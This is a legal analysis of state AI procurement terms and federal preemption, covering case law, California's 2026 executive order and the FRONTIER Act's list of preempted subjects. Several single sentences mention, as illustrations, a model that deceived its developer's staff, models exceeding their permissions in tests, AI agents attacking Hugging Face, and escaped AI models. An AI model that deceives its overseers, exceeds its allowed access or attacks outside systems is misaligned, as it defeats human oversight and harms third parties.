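The assumption here is again that Congress has reserved frontier AI safety to the federal government and exempted no state law. States could also write safety duties into their contracts to buy AI. A state agency might require a developer to promise to report incidents, as any other customer could. The market participant doctrine would offer some protection, because a state acting as a buyer rather than a regulator is generally not subject to preemption.

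A purchase contract does not need a purpose other than safety. A private hospital may reject a model it considers unsafe, and a state hospital may do the same. The important question is whether the state is seeking value from its own purchase or using its spending to govern what companies do elsewhere.

The Supreme Court first developed the doctrine under the Commerce Clause, which limits state interference with interstate trade even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Preemption is different because Congress has acted. Most of the leading cases on state spending and preemption involve the National Labor Relations Act, the federal law on unions and collective bargaining. The Act bars states from regulating much of what it covers, even with rules that are consistent with it, so these cases are useful guides to how courts might treat state spending if a federal law displaced state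 AI regulation in the same way.

### Wisconsin's list of labor-law violators

Wisconsin refused to buy from any company that had broken federal labor law in three separate cases within five years. Each ban lasted three years. In 1982 the state banned Gould Inc. because of four federal labor board orders against the company's divisions. None of those divisions was in Wisconsin, and Gould no longer owned any of them. The state also refused to buy other companies' products if they contained Gould's parts.

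The company sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously in its favor in *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations v. Gould Inc.* (1986). Wisconsin argued that it was only deciding how to spend its own money. Justice Blackmun called that "a distinction without a difference", because the state had conceded that it wanted to deter labor violations. The ban applied automatically, whatever Wisconsin was buying, so he could find no other credible purpose for it. The ban added a state punishment to the remedies Congress had chosen.

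Private companies could have boycotted Gould for the same reason, but Blackmun wrote that governments have a unique position of power and that federal law often bars them from spending decisions that private buyers may make. He said some state purchasing rules that affect labor relations could still be allowed, such as those that respond legitimately to "state procurement constraints or to local economic needs."

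### The Boston Harbor cleanup

Seven years later the Court upheld a purchasing condition that affected labor relations much more directly. A Massachusetts agency had to clean up Boston Harbor after a lawsuit over pollution, at an expected cost of $6.1 billion over ten years. The trial judge required construction to continue without interruption and made no allowance for strikes.

The agency's project manager negotiated an agreement in which the construction unions promised not to strike for ten years. In return, workers on the project had to join a union within seven days, and contractors would hire mainly through the unions. The agency made every successful bidder accept these terms, and an association of nonunion contractors sued.

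In *Building and Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders and Contractors* (1993), usually called *Boston Harbor*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the agency. Blackmun, who also wrote this opinion, reasoned that the agency was buying construction work and wanted it done quickly and cheaply. A private owner could have demanded the same agreement, which Congress had specifically allowed in the construction industry, and the condition applied to only one project. Preemption doctrines, he wrote, "apply only to state regulation" (FindLaw).

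Congress can withdraw this protection, because Blackmun was interpreting what Congress intended. He would not infer a limit on the state's purchasing without some express or implied sign that Congress wanted one. A federal AI statute that barred states from attaching safety terms to their own purchases would be such a sign. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, has a savings clause for procurement. The statute assumed here contains neither such a bar nor a savings clause for procurement, so a state would have to rely on *Boston Harbor*.

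In *Cardinal Towing v. City of Bedford* (1999), the Fifth Circuit turned the Supreme Court's reasoning into two questions:

1. Does the condition serve the government's own interest in efficient procurement, judged by how private buyers behave?
2. Is the condition narrow enough to show that its main goal was not to promote a general policy?

In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, a yes to either question can be enough. The Ninth Circuit also held in *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2007) that efficient procurement can serve purposes besides saving money. The case concerned local rules requiring public agencies to choose cleaner vehicles. California could cite the decision to defend paying more for a safer model.

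### Grants in California and a boycott of Burma

California lost the next major case because its rule covered far more than its own purchases. A 2000 law applied to employers that received state grants, or more than $10,000 a year from state programs. It barred them from using that money to influence whether their workers unionized. Employers could still spend their own money for that purpose, but they had to keep records showing that no state funds had contributed. If an employer mixed state funds with its own, the law presumed that some of the money spent this way was the state's.

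In *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008), seven U.S. Supreme Court justices held that federal labor law preempted these provisions. Justice Stevens thought it "beyond dispute" that California had acted as a regulator, since the law was neither tailored to one job nor a response to a purchasing need. Violators owed three times the amount they had misspent and any taxpayer could sue, which would discourage employers from campaigning even with their own funds.

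Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Ginsburg, dissented because California had only told employers not to campaign "on our dime". He argued that refusing to pay for something differs from forcing a company to do it, as Wisconsin had tried to do. The dissent would help a state that merely declined to fund dangerous AI research much more than one whose contract required a company to write a safety framework for everything it did.

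In 1996 Massachusetts generally barred state agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma, to influence its military government, which was suppressing the democratic opposition. An agency could still accept such a company's bid if no acceptable competing bid came within 10 percent of it. Three months later Congress passed its own sanctions and gave the president discretion to strengthen or suspend them.

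The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Massachusetts in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000, text at FindLaw). Justice Souter found that the state's inflexible ban undermined the president's control over sanctions and punished business that Congress had chosen to allow. The state law was preempted even though both governments wanted democracy in Burma. Souter cited *Gould* to reject the argument that a state can avoid preemption just by using its spending power.

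*Crosby* rests on conflict preemption, and the Court declined to decide whether Congress had also occupied the field. The case also involved foreign policy, where the federal interest is unusually strong. The decision would still matter if Congress let a federal agency decide when a developer's safety plan was good enough, because a state that refused to buy from a developer with a federally approved plan would be replacing the agency's judgment with its own.

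### Five contract terms

If California's Department of Motor Vehicles wanted to buy an AI model to answer drivers' questions, it could impose any of five terms, from requiring a report on the model to banning certain vendors.

| Contract term | What the department gains as a buyer | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A report on the model it is buying | Evidence that the model suits the job | Survives |
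| Notice of incidents affecting state systems | Time to protect drivers' records and keep services running | Survives |
| Notice of all the developer's incidents anywhere | Some warnings about its own model, and much that it cannot use | Probably falls |
| A safety framework for the whole company | Some assurance about the vendor | Probably falls |
| A ban on buying anything from a vendor without a framework | Little that relates to a particular purchase | Falls |

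Requiring the model report is ordinary purchasing practice. The department needs to know how often the model gives wrong answers, what it does with personal data and whether anyone outside the company has tested it. Because the department would connect the model to its own computers, it could also ask whether the model had exceeded its permissions in tests, even if the answer was also relevant to catastrophic risk.

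A state can just as easily defend requiring vendors to report incidents that affect its systems. If an attacker used the model to extract drivers' records, the department would need to shut off access and warn people. Many private contracts already require a supplier to report a security breach involving the customer's data. The contract term should also cover failures that make the service unreliable without affecting the state's data.

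Purchasing becomes regulation at the third step, when the developer's duty no longer depends on what the state has bought, though the change is gradual. If the same model leaked a bank's records, the department would want to know because the fault might also affect drivers, and a private customer could reasonably ask for the same warning. But the department has no comparable use for a report that an unreleased model deceived the developer's staff. A contract requiring that report would recreate SB 53's incident rule for companies that sell to the state.

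California could keep part of the third term by limiting it to incidents involving the purchased model, or another model with the same fault. The contract could require notice only if the incident might affect the state's use. With that wording, California would lose many reports about internal models, including some of the most important for preventing a catastrophe.

The fourth term, a company-wide framework, is harder to classify. Private customers often ask a software vendor for an audit of its security controls, and those controls may protect several products. The department could therefore require a security plan for every system that handles drivers' data. It would have more trouble explaining why a vendor must set thresholds for models that might help make biological weapons in order to answer questions about license renewals.

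The state could answer that a developer careless about one model may be careless about the others. That is a plausible concern for a buyer, but the same reasoning would justify almost any rule about a vendor's business. The Seventh Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in Illinois, struck down a county's labor conditions for contractors in *Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce v. Milwaukee County* (2005), partly because they would affect the contractors' private work. A framework governing every frontier model would have a much larger effect outside the state's contract.

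The ban closely resembles the one in *Gould*. It would stop California from buying a company's email service or cloud storage because the company lacked a safety plan for frontier models. The state would be adding a punishment for breaking federal law if the federal statute required such plans, and setting its own standard in a field governed by federal law if it did not. Replacing the ban with a price preference might not help, since Massachusetts lost even though its law let a listed company win with a much lower bid.

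Remedies also matter, because a private customer can cancel a contract, withhold payment or seek compensation for a breach, but cannot impose a $1 million fine for a false statement to the public. In *American Trucking Associations v. City of Los Angeles* (2013), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the parking and truck-sign requirements in the Port of Los Angeles's contracts with trucking companies. The port had business reasons for the contracts, but the city backed them with criminal penalties, which a private landlord cannot impose.

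### What California has asked AI vendors to do

California has moved toward using its contracts to influence AI companies, though not yet toward SB 53's duties. Governor Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) on March 30, 2026. He gave two state departments 120 days to recommend certifications in which companies would attest to and explain their safeguards. The listed topics were:

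- illegal content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent;
- models that show harmful bias, or lack governance to reduce it;
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including free speech, voting and protection against unlawful surveillance.

The list is not exhaustive, and Newsom also referred to public safety, so the departments could have proposed terms on catastrophic risk. But the order itself requires neither a frontier safety framework nor notice of incidents. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) describes the order as legally modest because it asks only for recommendations. The recommendations were due on July 28, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of California issued order on artificial intelligence procurement standards*. It is unclear whether the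 state has adopted any of them.

The proposed certifications are broader than a product report because they would cover the safeguards a company uses to prevent misuse of "their technologies", without expressly limiting this to the technology California buys. Certifying those safeguards is less demanding than having to change them, but the certifications are broad enough to come close to the fourth term. The departments could reduce the preemption risk by asking only about the product and the systems that support it.

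Newsom also asked for recommendations on denying state contracts to companies that courts had found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. This resembles Wisconsin's list of labor-law violators, because a company could lose state business over a court's finding about its conduct elsewhere. Wisconsin's list was preempted, but a rule like this would not necessarily be, because federal labor law gives one agency central control over enforcement, whereas states can often add their own remedies for violations of privacy and civil rights.

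The governor's explanation of the order would hurt the state in court. The order's preamble calls public procurement one of the most powerful tools for governments "to shape market behavior". Newsom also promised to "use every tool we have" to make companies protect people's rights (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*, 2026). A developer could quote both statements as evidence that California was setting policy. The statements would matter less if the eventual contract terms dealt only with the state's own systems.

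The order also covers companies that the federal government designates as supply-chain risks. California's information security chief reviews each new designation, and if the chief considers it improper, state departments receive guidance on continuing to buy from the company. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to support certain surveillance and weapons uses, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*. Continuing to buy a product is easier to defend than boycotting a company to change its conduct. But if Congress made such designations binding on the states, California could not avoid them by arguing that it was acting as a customer.

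Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) points out that the order does not have the force of law and does not tell agencies to reconsider existing contracts. Under procurement guidelines that followed a 2023 order, California already asked bidders to disclose whether their products included generative AI. That disclosure helps an agency understand what it is buying and would be very unlikely to fall within a field of safety regulation reserved to the federal government.

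In the summer of 2026 California also agreed on terms for buying Anthropic's Claude. The announcement, which EIN Presswire republished as *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership*, describes a 50 percent discount for state departments, cities and counties, and free training and technical help. It mentions no safety framework or incident notice. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53's incident reports, was already using Claude to find and fix weaknesses in state software, so it also has an interest as a customer in hearing about faults in the model.

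Other states have acted as cautious users of AI. In early 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia barred the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices, largely over data security concerns. The bans were meant to protect the states' own computers and did not restrict private users, so they are easier to defend as a buyer's decision than California's aim of shaping the market. However, they impose no duties on the developer.

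The federal government has written more detailed terms for its own purchases. The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, adopted a clause that covers AI delivered to or used by the government, but generally not the tools contractors use internally. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reported that agencies can test a language model for safety and stop using it at any time. Preemption does not restrict federal purchasing, but the clause would give states an example of terms a government wants as a customer. A state that limited its own clause to the same kinds of AI would have a good answer to the first question in *Cardinal Towing*.

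### How much a state contract is worth

Claims about California's bargaining power are stronger than the evidence supports. The Government Contractor (2026), a legal newsletter, expected the state's standard terms to affect companies' AI policies nationally or even globally. Bloomberg Government's commentary described California as a market that AI vendors could not afford to leave. Neither shows how much a developer would give up to keep the state's business.

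Total state spending on frontier models is hard to establish, partly because many agencies buy AI separately or as part of other software. California has no statewide budget for the Claude agreement, so each department pays from its own funds, according to Blaze Media's *Embattled Gavin Newsom pushes a big AI discount* (2026). A state spokeswoman said no department had used the new contract by the Monday after the announcement. That was too early to judge demand, but a statewide agreement does not guarantee large sales.

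California has about 250,000 state employees, not counting its public universities. If the state bought each of them an AI license at an assumed $15 a month, it would pay roughly $45 million a year. That is 9 percent of the $500 million in revenue above which SB 53 treats a developer as large, and a much smaller share of the biggest AI companies' revenue. Purchases by cities and universities would raise the total, as would heavy automated use. Buying licenses only for staff who needed them would lower it.

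The state's leverage also depends on what it asks for. A developer that already tests its models for business customers could give California the same test report at little cost. It might also agree to notify the state of incidents, since losing a public customer could damage its reputation. But few companies would delay a new frontier model for a $45 million contract if the delay threatened much larger sales elsewhere.

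The Burma law is limited evidence of how companies respond. The trade association that sued had 34 members on the state's restricted list, and three of them withdrew from Burma after Massachusetts passed the law. Souter's opinion does not establish that the law caused those withdrawals. Even if the law did cause them, most of the listed members stayed. An AI purchasing rule that succeeded would also face a legal problem, because the more it changed companies' conduct outside their state contracts, the more it would look like regulation.

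States could increase their bargaining power by agreeing on the same purchasing terms, since a developer that refused them would lose more sales. But this would weaken the claim that each state was responding to its own needs. In *Gould*, Justice Blackmun worried about several states adding punishments for the same labor violations, and at least four other states already had laws similar to the one at issue. A shared form for reporting faults in purchased products would be less likely to be preempted than a joint refusal to buy from developers without safety frameworks.

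### Models and developers outside the contract

Unlike SB 53, a purchasing rule applies only to developers that sell to the state. A company could avoid the contractual duties by refusing state business and still sell to everyone else in California.

Procurement conditions also leave a gap for models that a developer uses only internally. A contract for a released model could require information about an earlier version with the same fault, but it could not easily cover a separate research model that no state employee would use. For example, a notice clause limited to state systems would not have required OpenAI to report its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face unless the attack affected California's data or services.

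A state agency can use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, without buying anything from the developer. It could run the model on its own computers or pay another company to host it. The hosting company could promise to report outages and break-ins, but it might know little about how the developer tested the model. The agency could refuse to use a model without enough published information, but it would have no contract with the developer under which to demand more.

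The same difficulty arises when a state buys software that contains another company's model. The state's contract can include flow-down terms, which require the software company to obtain promises from its suppliers. The federal purchasing clause applies such terms only to subcontractors that handle government data. A state could adopt the same limit to keep its terms tied to its own purchase, but then a developer that supplied a model without receiving that data would not have to give notice.

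## What happens when federal law names the subjects it takes over

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Congress is considering, lists three subjects on which states may not impose new duties on AI developers, rather than reserving all of frontier AI safety to the federal government. It also exempts four kinds of state law. The list defines the subjects by what a developer has to do, whatever the state's reason for requiring it. Giving SB 53 a consumer purpose would therefore do little to avoid preemption under this bill, while a state rule on an unlisted subject might not need a new purpose.

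Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with two more members of each party. They had developed it as part of the broader Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

Its duties resemble those in the state laws and apply above the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it. All frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The federal definition of an incident is wider than California's because it includes the theft of model weights even if nobody is hurt. The largest developers would also need a licensed outside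 organization to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

States would keep a role in enforcing the federal rules, even if they lost their own, as California could. A state attorney general who opted in could receive federal reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

### The three subjects

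Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers:

- **Risk transparency:** a developer's disclosure to a state, the public or anyone else of how it manages catastrophic risks or what its tests found about them. Facts about a model's capabilities, training or deployment are included if the disclosure relates to those risks.
- **Outside auditing:** an assessment, by someone other than the developer, of its work on catastrophic risks or its compliance with rules for reducing them.
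- **Incident reporting:** a developer's reports to any government body about safety or security incidents involving an AI model, or about other events that bear on catastrophic harm.

The first subject, "frontier AI risk transparency", undermines the consumer defense of SB 53. A developer could cite SB 53's title and its findings on transparency, which otherwise help California, as evidence that the law falls within that subject. Sending the information to consumers wouldn't avoid this problem, because the clause covers disclosure to anyone. A title alone would not decide the matter, because a product label that gave only a model's languages and release date would fall outside the list, whatever the state called it.

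The second subject could affect more than audits, because it includes any requirement to register or obtain approval in connection with developing or releasing a model, if the requirement relates to reducing catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois bar large developers from operating without a current ownership filing, which looks like such a requirement. The states could answer that naming a company's owners does nothing to reduce catastrophic risk.

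Whether the third subject covers a report depends on who receives it. California could not avoid preemption by having its incident reports sent to a consumer agency, because that agency is still a government body. A notice to customers whose accounts an AI system had entered would fall outside the third subject. It would also fall outside the first, unless it told them about catastrophic risk.

The list is also broader than the bill's own duties. The headings refer to "frontier AI", but the text refers to "an AI model" of any size, and the definition of a developer has no computing threshold. A state therefore might be unable to require incident reports from a smaller developer that owed no federal report. Read literally, the incident clause could preempt California's rule requiring companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions to the Department of Motor Vehicles. A court would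 probably use the headings to avoid that result, but Congress could prevent the argument by writing "frontier model" in the clause.

### What the list leaves out

Whistleblower protection is not on the list. The third subject covers reporting "by a developer", so it does not include an employee's report to the Attorney General, and a ban on punishing that employee does not make the developer disclose anything. SB 53's internal reporting channel is less clearly outside the third subject. A developer has to give an employee who uses the channel monthly updates on its investigation, and it could argue that these are disclosures to another person about how it manages catastrophic risk. California would reply that the clause covers only disclosures to outsiders, though its text contains no such limit.

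The list also omits rules that directly require safety. A state law that required a particular test before release, or banned the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, would not be a rule on disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. The New York legislature included such a release ban in the original RAISE Act before replacing the text. Section 9 could bar a state from asking what a developer's safety plan contains but leave it free, at least under this clause, to prohibit the model. Developers would challenge such a prohibition on other grounds, including implied preemption.

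### Four exemptions

The bill preserves state power to adopt or enforce:

1. generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers;
2. laws on how deployers and users use AI, including consumer, privacy, contract and civil-rights laws;
3. laws that protect minors from harms arising from the use of AI;
4. rules on the procurement or use of AI by state governments.

The second exemption applies only if the state imposes no substantive obligations on developers "with respect to model development, training, evaluation, or release", a condition that matters for consumer law. A state could require a hospital to tell patients that it uses a chatbot, but could not rely on this exemption to make the chatbot's developer publish test results. A company that both trains and sells a model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, counts as a developer because the bill's definition excludes only an entity that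 is "solely a deployer".

A state law that falls outside the exemptions is preempted only if it also concerns one of the three subjects. For example, California could still require OpenAI to tell customers ChatGPT's price or which languages it supports.

| State rule | Within the three subjects? | Does an exemption apply? | Result under section 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer: SB 53's framework and risk summaries, with new consumer findings | Yes | No | Falls |
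| Consumer: languages, restrictions and similar facts, shown before purchase | No | Not needed | Survives |
| Consumer: a suit over a false safety claim | Possibly | Yes, if the law covers all businesses | Survives |
| Consumer: notice to residents whose accounts an automated system has entered | Probably not | Yes, if all businesses owe it | Survives |
| Employment: a ban on retaliation or on contracts that silence employees | No | Not needed | Survives |
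| Employment: SB 53's internal reporting channel | Arguably | No | Probably survives |
| Procurement: a report on the purchased model and notice of incidents affecting state systems | Yes | Yes | Survives |
| Procurement: a company-wide safety framework from any AI vendor | Yes | Probably | Probably survives |
| Procurement: a ban on buying anything from a vendor without a framework | Yes | Doubtful | Uncertain |

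The FRONTIER Act's procurement exemption changes the analysis most. The exemption is not limited to terms that serve the state's needs as a buyer, so a contract requiring a company-wide safety framework could survive, though it would probably fail under a statute with no exemptions. But the exemption is for buying "AI systems", so it would not clearly protect a state that refused to buy a company's email service because the company lacked a safety framework. It also refers only to purchasing "by State governments", so it may not cover a city's purchasing rules.

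The third exemption gives states another basis for legislating, the protection of children. Utah's HB 286, which failed in 2026, shows how a court might divide a law with several aims. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill would have required a public safety plan, incident reports to a state office within 15 days, a right for whistleblowers to sue, and a child protection plan for widely used chatbots. Section 9 would bar the first two as they applied to catastrophic risk and incidents. The whistleblower provision would fall outside Section 9's list of preempted subjects, and the child protection plan would be exempt. A state could not save a requirement to report on biological weapons by adding it to the child protection plan, because the exemption covers only laws "specifically relating" to protecting minors.

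### Which obligations are "new"?

Under Section 9, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three subjects. The bill does not define "new", which has at least three possible meanings.

| Meaning of "new" | SB 53, passed in 2025 | A similar law passed after the federal act |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted after the federal act | Survives | Falls |
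| Additional to the federal duties | Falls only where it adds something | Falls only where it adds something |
| Created by the state law itself | Falls | Falls |

The sponsors evidently want the clause to preempt existing state laws. Trahan's summary of the July bill says the clause "is aimed at" closely related state laws, and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The word "enforce" supports that reading, because a clause meant only for future laws would hardly need it. But a judge who gives little weight to a sponsor's summary would still have to explain what "new" adds, since the word would be unnecessary if every obligation a state creates were new.

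The middle reading would also cause trouble. If a developer had to send the same incident report to the federal Under Secretary and to California's Office of Emergency Services, California could argue that the second copy is not a new obligation because the developer has already written the report. The developer could argue that it now answers to a second government, with separate penalties. A court would probably side with the developer, since the bill covers reporting "to any State", but Congress could avoid the dispute by naming a date or deleting the word.

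Section 9 has no start date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the president signed the bill. Large developers would have a year to publish their first federal framework and arrange their first compliance audit. If Section 9 preempted existing state laws immediately, those developers could go up to a year without a state or federal duty to publish a framework. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready.

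### When does a law target AI developers?

The first exemption protects generally applicable laws that "do not target" AI developers. The Institute for Law & AI found that experts agree on very little about what "generally applicable" means in proposals like this one, except that such a law does not single out AI.

Some laws are easy to classify. New York's whistleblower law applies to every industry, and SB 53 applies only to companies that train very large models. A law that required any business to report a computation of more than 10^26 operations would be harder to classify. Its text would not mention AI, but in practice it might affect only AI developers. A court that looked at how the law worked would probably find that it targeted them.

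A law could also apply to everyone in practice and still be motivated by concerns about AI. After hearings about escaped AI models, California might require every software company to report security failures that endanger essential services. The exemption protects this law if "target" refers to whom the law covers. But if it refers to what legislators had in mind, a developer could cite the hearings as evidence against the state, as Entergy did in Vermont. The first reading fits the text better, because the exemption describes laws, not legislators. The second would bring back disputes about motive that the list of subjects otherwise avoids.

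Court orders may also be preempted, because section 9 applies to an "order, or other requirement" as well as to legislation. California's ban on unfair business practices is generally applicable, but an order under it can bind a single AI company. Four nonprofits sued in November to stop five companies from developing more capable systems. Section 9 would not bar that order, because it would not concern disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. Florida's request to prevent OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight is more vulnerable to preemption, since the oversight could count as auditing. Florida would have to argue that an order under a general consumer law keeps that law's exemption even though it names one developer.

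### The June draft and the line between development and use

The sponsors' earlier draft of the bill, from June, took a different approach. It would have preempted state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models, but left states free to regulate how people use and deploy them. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft would also have preserved general laws and common-law remedies, such as negligence suits. The preemption would have ended three years after the act passed.

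Trahan told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that the federal government would govern the model itself and states would govern what happened after a company released it, such as its use in hiring, housing or healthcare. She said she would accept preemption only alongside the strongest possible federal standard, and that the three-year limit would force Congress to review the arrangement.

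Giving a state law a new purpose would not have avoided preemption under that draft either, because preemption depended on which activity the state regulated. The draft also covered laws unrelated to catastrophes. In a fact sheet, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would preempt California's training-data law, AB 2013, which applies to developers of any size. It would also have preempted part of SB 942, which requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark generated images, audio and video.

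Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) objected that developers control the training data, fine-tuning and safety techniques, so most of the work of making a model safe is done before anyone deploys it. A state could tell a hospital not to use a biased model but could not tell the developer to fix it. The objection is strong for defects that only the developer can correct, but weaker for harms that depend on the setting, such as when an employer uses a general chatbot to reject job applicants.

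Legal researchers disagreed about how much state law the draft would displace. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought it was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but considered its preemption so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replied that he had overlooked the word "model". It argued that building an application on top of a model is AI development but not AI model development, so the draft left states free to regulate applications. That is a fair reading of the text, but the two California laws in Trahan's fact sheet show that even preemption limited to "model development" would have displaced rules about copyright, privacy and deceptive images.

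| State rule | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Falls | Falls, unless "new" spares existing laws |
| Publish training-data summaries (AB 2013) | Falls, by Trahan's account | Probably survives |
| Run a required safety test before release | Falls | Not on the list |
| Do not punish whistleblowers at AI companies | Unclear | Not on the list |
| Tell patients when a hospital uses AI | Survives | Survives |
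| End date for preemption | Three years after enactment | None |

AB 2013 would probably survive the July bill because a summary of training data usually does not relate to catastrophic risk. The whistleblower row is unclear for June because the draft had its own protection for AI employees and Trahan's office thought whistleblower standards belonged at the federal level, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In the July bill, the sponsors dropped that protection and narrowed the subjects that federal law would take over, but made the preemption permanent.

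### A federal floor

On November 19, Trahan released a new summary that replaced the bar on state laws with floor preemption, which would displace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. She had not published the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

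The July version made little visible progress. As of September 9, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action after the bill's referral to committee on July 23, and news accounts from late November and early December mention no vote. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

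The federal minimum wage is a floor. Employers must pay at least the federal rate, and a state can require more. Two wages are easy to compare, but it is harder to tell which of two safety laws is more protective. If the rewrite kept the June draft's 15-day deadline for incident reports and the July bill's wider definition of an incident, New York's law would require faster reporting but cover fewer incidents.

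A court could compare the state and federal laws as a whole or provision by provision. Comparing individual provisions would let New York keep its 72-hour deadline for the incidents it covers, while the federal deadline applied to the rest. Federal medical-privacy rules also leave stricter state laws in place, and they reduce disputes by defining what "more stringent" means for several kinds of rule. Trahan's rewrite would need to include similar definitions or name an agency to decide which law is stricter.

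A federal floor would also give California a reason to prove that SB 53 protects the public from catastrophic risk better than federal law does, instead of stressing that it informs consumers. A state that had rewritten its findings to play down safety would find that harder to prove.

### Preemption beyond the list

When a federal law names three subjects it takes over, the Supreme Court considers it reasonable to infer that Congress meant to leave everything else to the states, but does not treat that inference as a rule.

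In *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995), two tractor-trailers without antilock brakes jackknifed in Georgia, killing one man and seriously injuring another. The victims' families sued the manufacturers for not fitting the brakes. A federal statute barred states from having a different standard wherever a federal safety standard was in effect. But a court had struck down the relevant brake standard years earlier and regulators had not replaced it, so this express preemption clause did not apply. The manufacturers argued that the suits were still preempted because they conflicted with federal law. Justice Thomas wrote that an express clause does not entirely rule out implied preemption, but he found no conflict because no federal standard was in effect.

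*Geier v. American Honda* (2000) shows that federal law can preempt a state claim even when a savings clause covers it. Alexis Geier was injured when she drove her 1987 Honda into a tree, and she argued that the car was defective because it had seat belts but no airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers phase in a mix of airbags and other automatic restraints, starting with a tenth of their cars. Under the statute's savings clause, complying with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that this clause took her suit outside the express preemption provision but did not protect it from ordinary conflict preemption. Her suit was preempted because requiring airbags in every car would have obstructed the gradual phase-in and the mix of restraints that regulators wanted.

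A federal statute with an express preemption clause can also preempt a field by implication. In *Kansas v. Garcia*, the Court first found that the immigration statute's express clause did not apply, then considered whether Congress had occupied a field. But a detailed list of preempted subjects with exemptions is good evidence that Congress did not mean to occupy a wider field. Trahan's summary describes section 9 as matching preemption to the functions "the Act occupies". That phrase refers to the same three subjects, so it would add little to a developer's argument for field preemption.

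Conflict preemption is the greater danger for state rules outside the list. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued before a full finding would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90 days unless renewed. The bill makes this the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on that ground, but it does not mention state officials. If the Secretary ended an order after the developer fixed the problem, and a state then banned the same model for the same reason, the developer could argue, as Honda did, that the state was undoing a federal decision. If the Secretary had never considered the model, the case would be closer to *Myrick*.

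*Geier* also limits the procurement exemption. The bill provides that nothing "in this section" affects state purchasing, so a purchasing rule could still conflict with other sections. If a state refused to buy any model until its developer adopted a framework different from the federal one, it would have to show how its rule differs from the Massachusetts law on Burma. A contract term about the state's own systems would face no serious risk of preemption.

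Section 5 of the bill would also displace state law. It would make licensed assessors immune from suits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. This immunity would override state negligence law, even though that law applies to everyone, because the first exemption covers only preemption under section 9.

Courts might also be less inclined to interpret the federal law in states' favor. The Supreme Court held in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) that when a statute has an express preemption clause, courts should focus on the clause's wording without presuming that Congress left state law in place. Lower courts disagree about how far that applies to traditional state subjects, such as health and safety.

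### The White House, the FTC and the FCC

While Congress considers the bill, the Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws through agencies, but none of these efforts has the force of a statute.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It is a proposal to Congress, so a judge could not use it to strike down SB 53. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, said the framework underlined the urgency of American leadership in AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called it "light on protection", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

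The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, went further on July 1, when it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be impliedly preempted to the extent that it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado had already replaced that act with a narrower one in May. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

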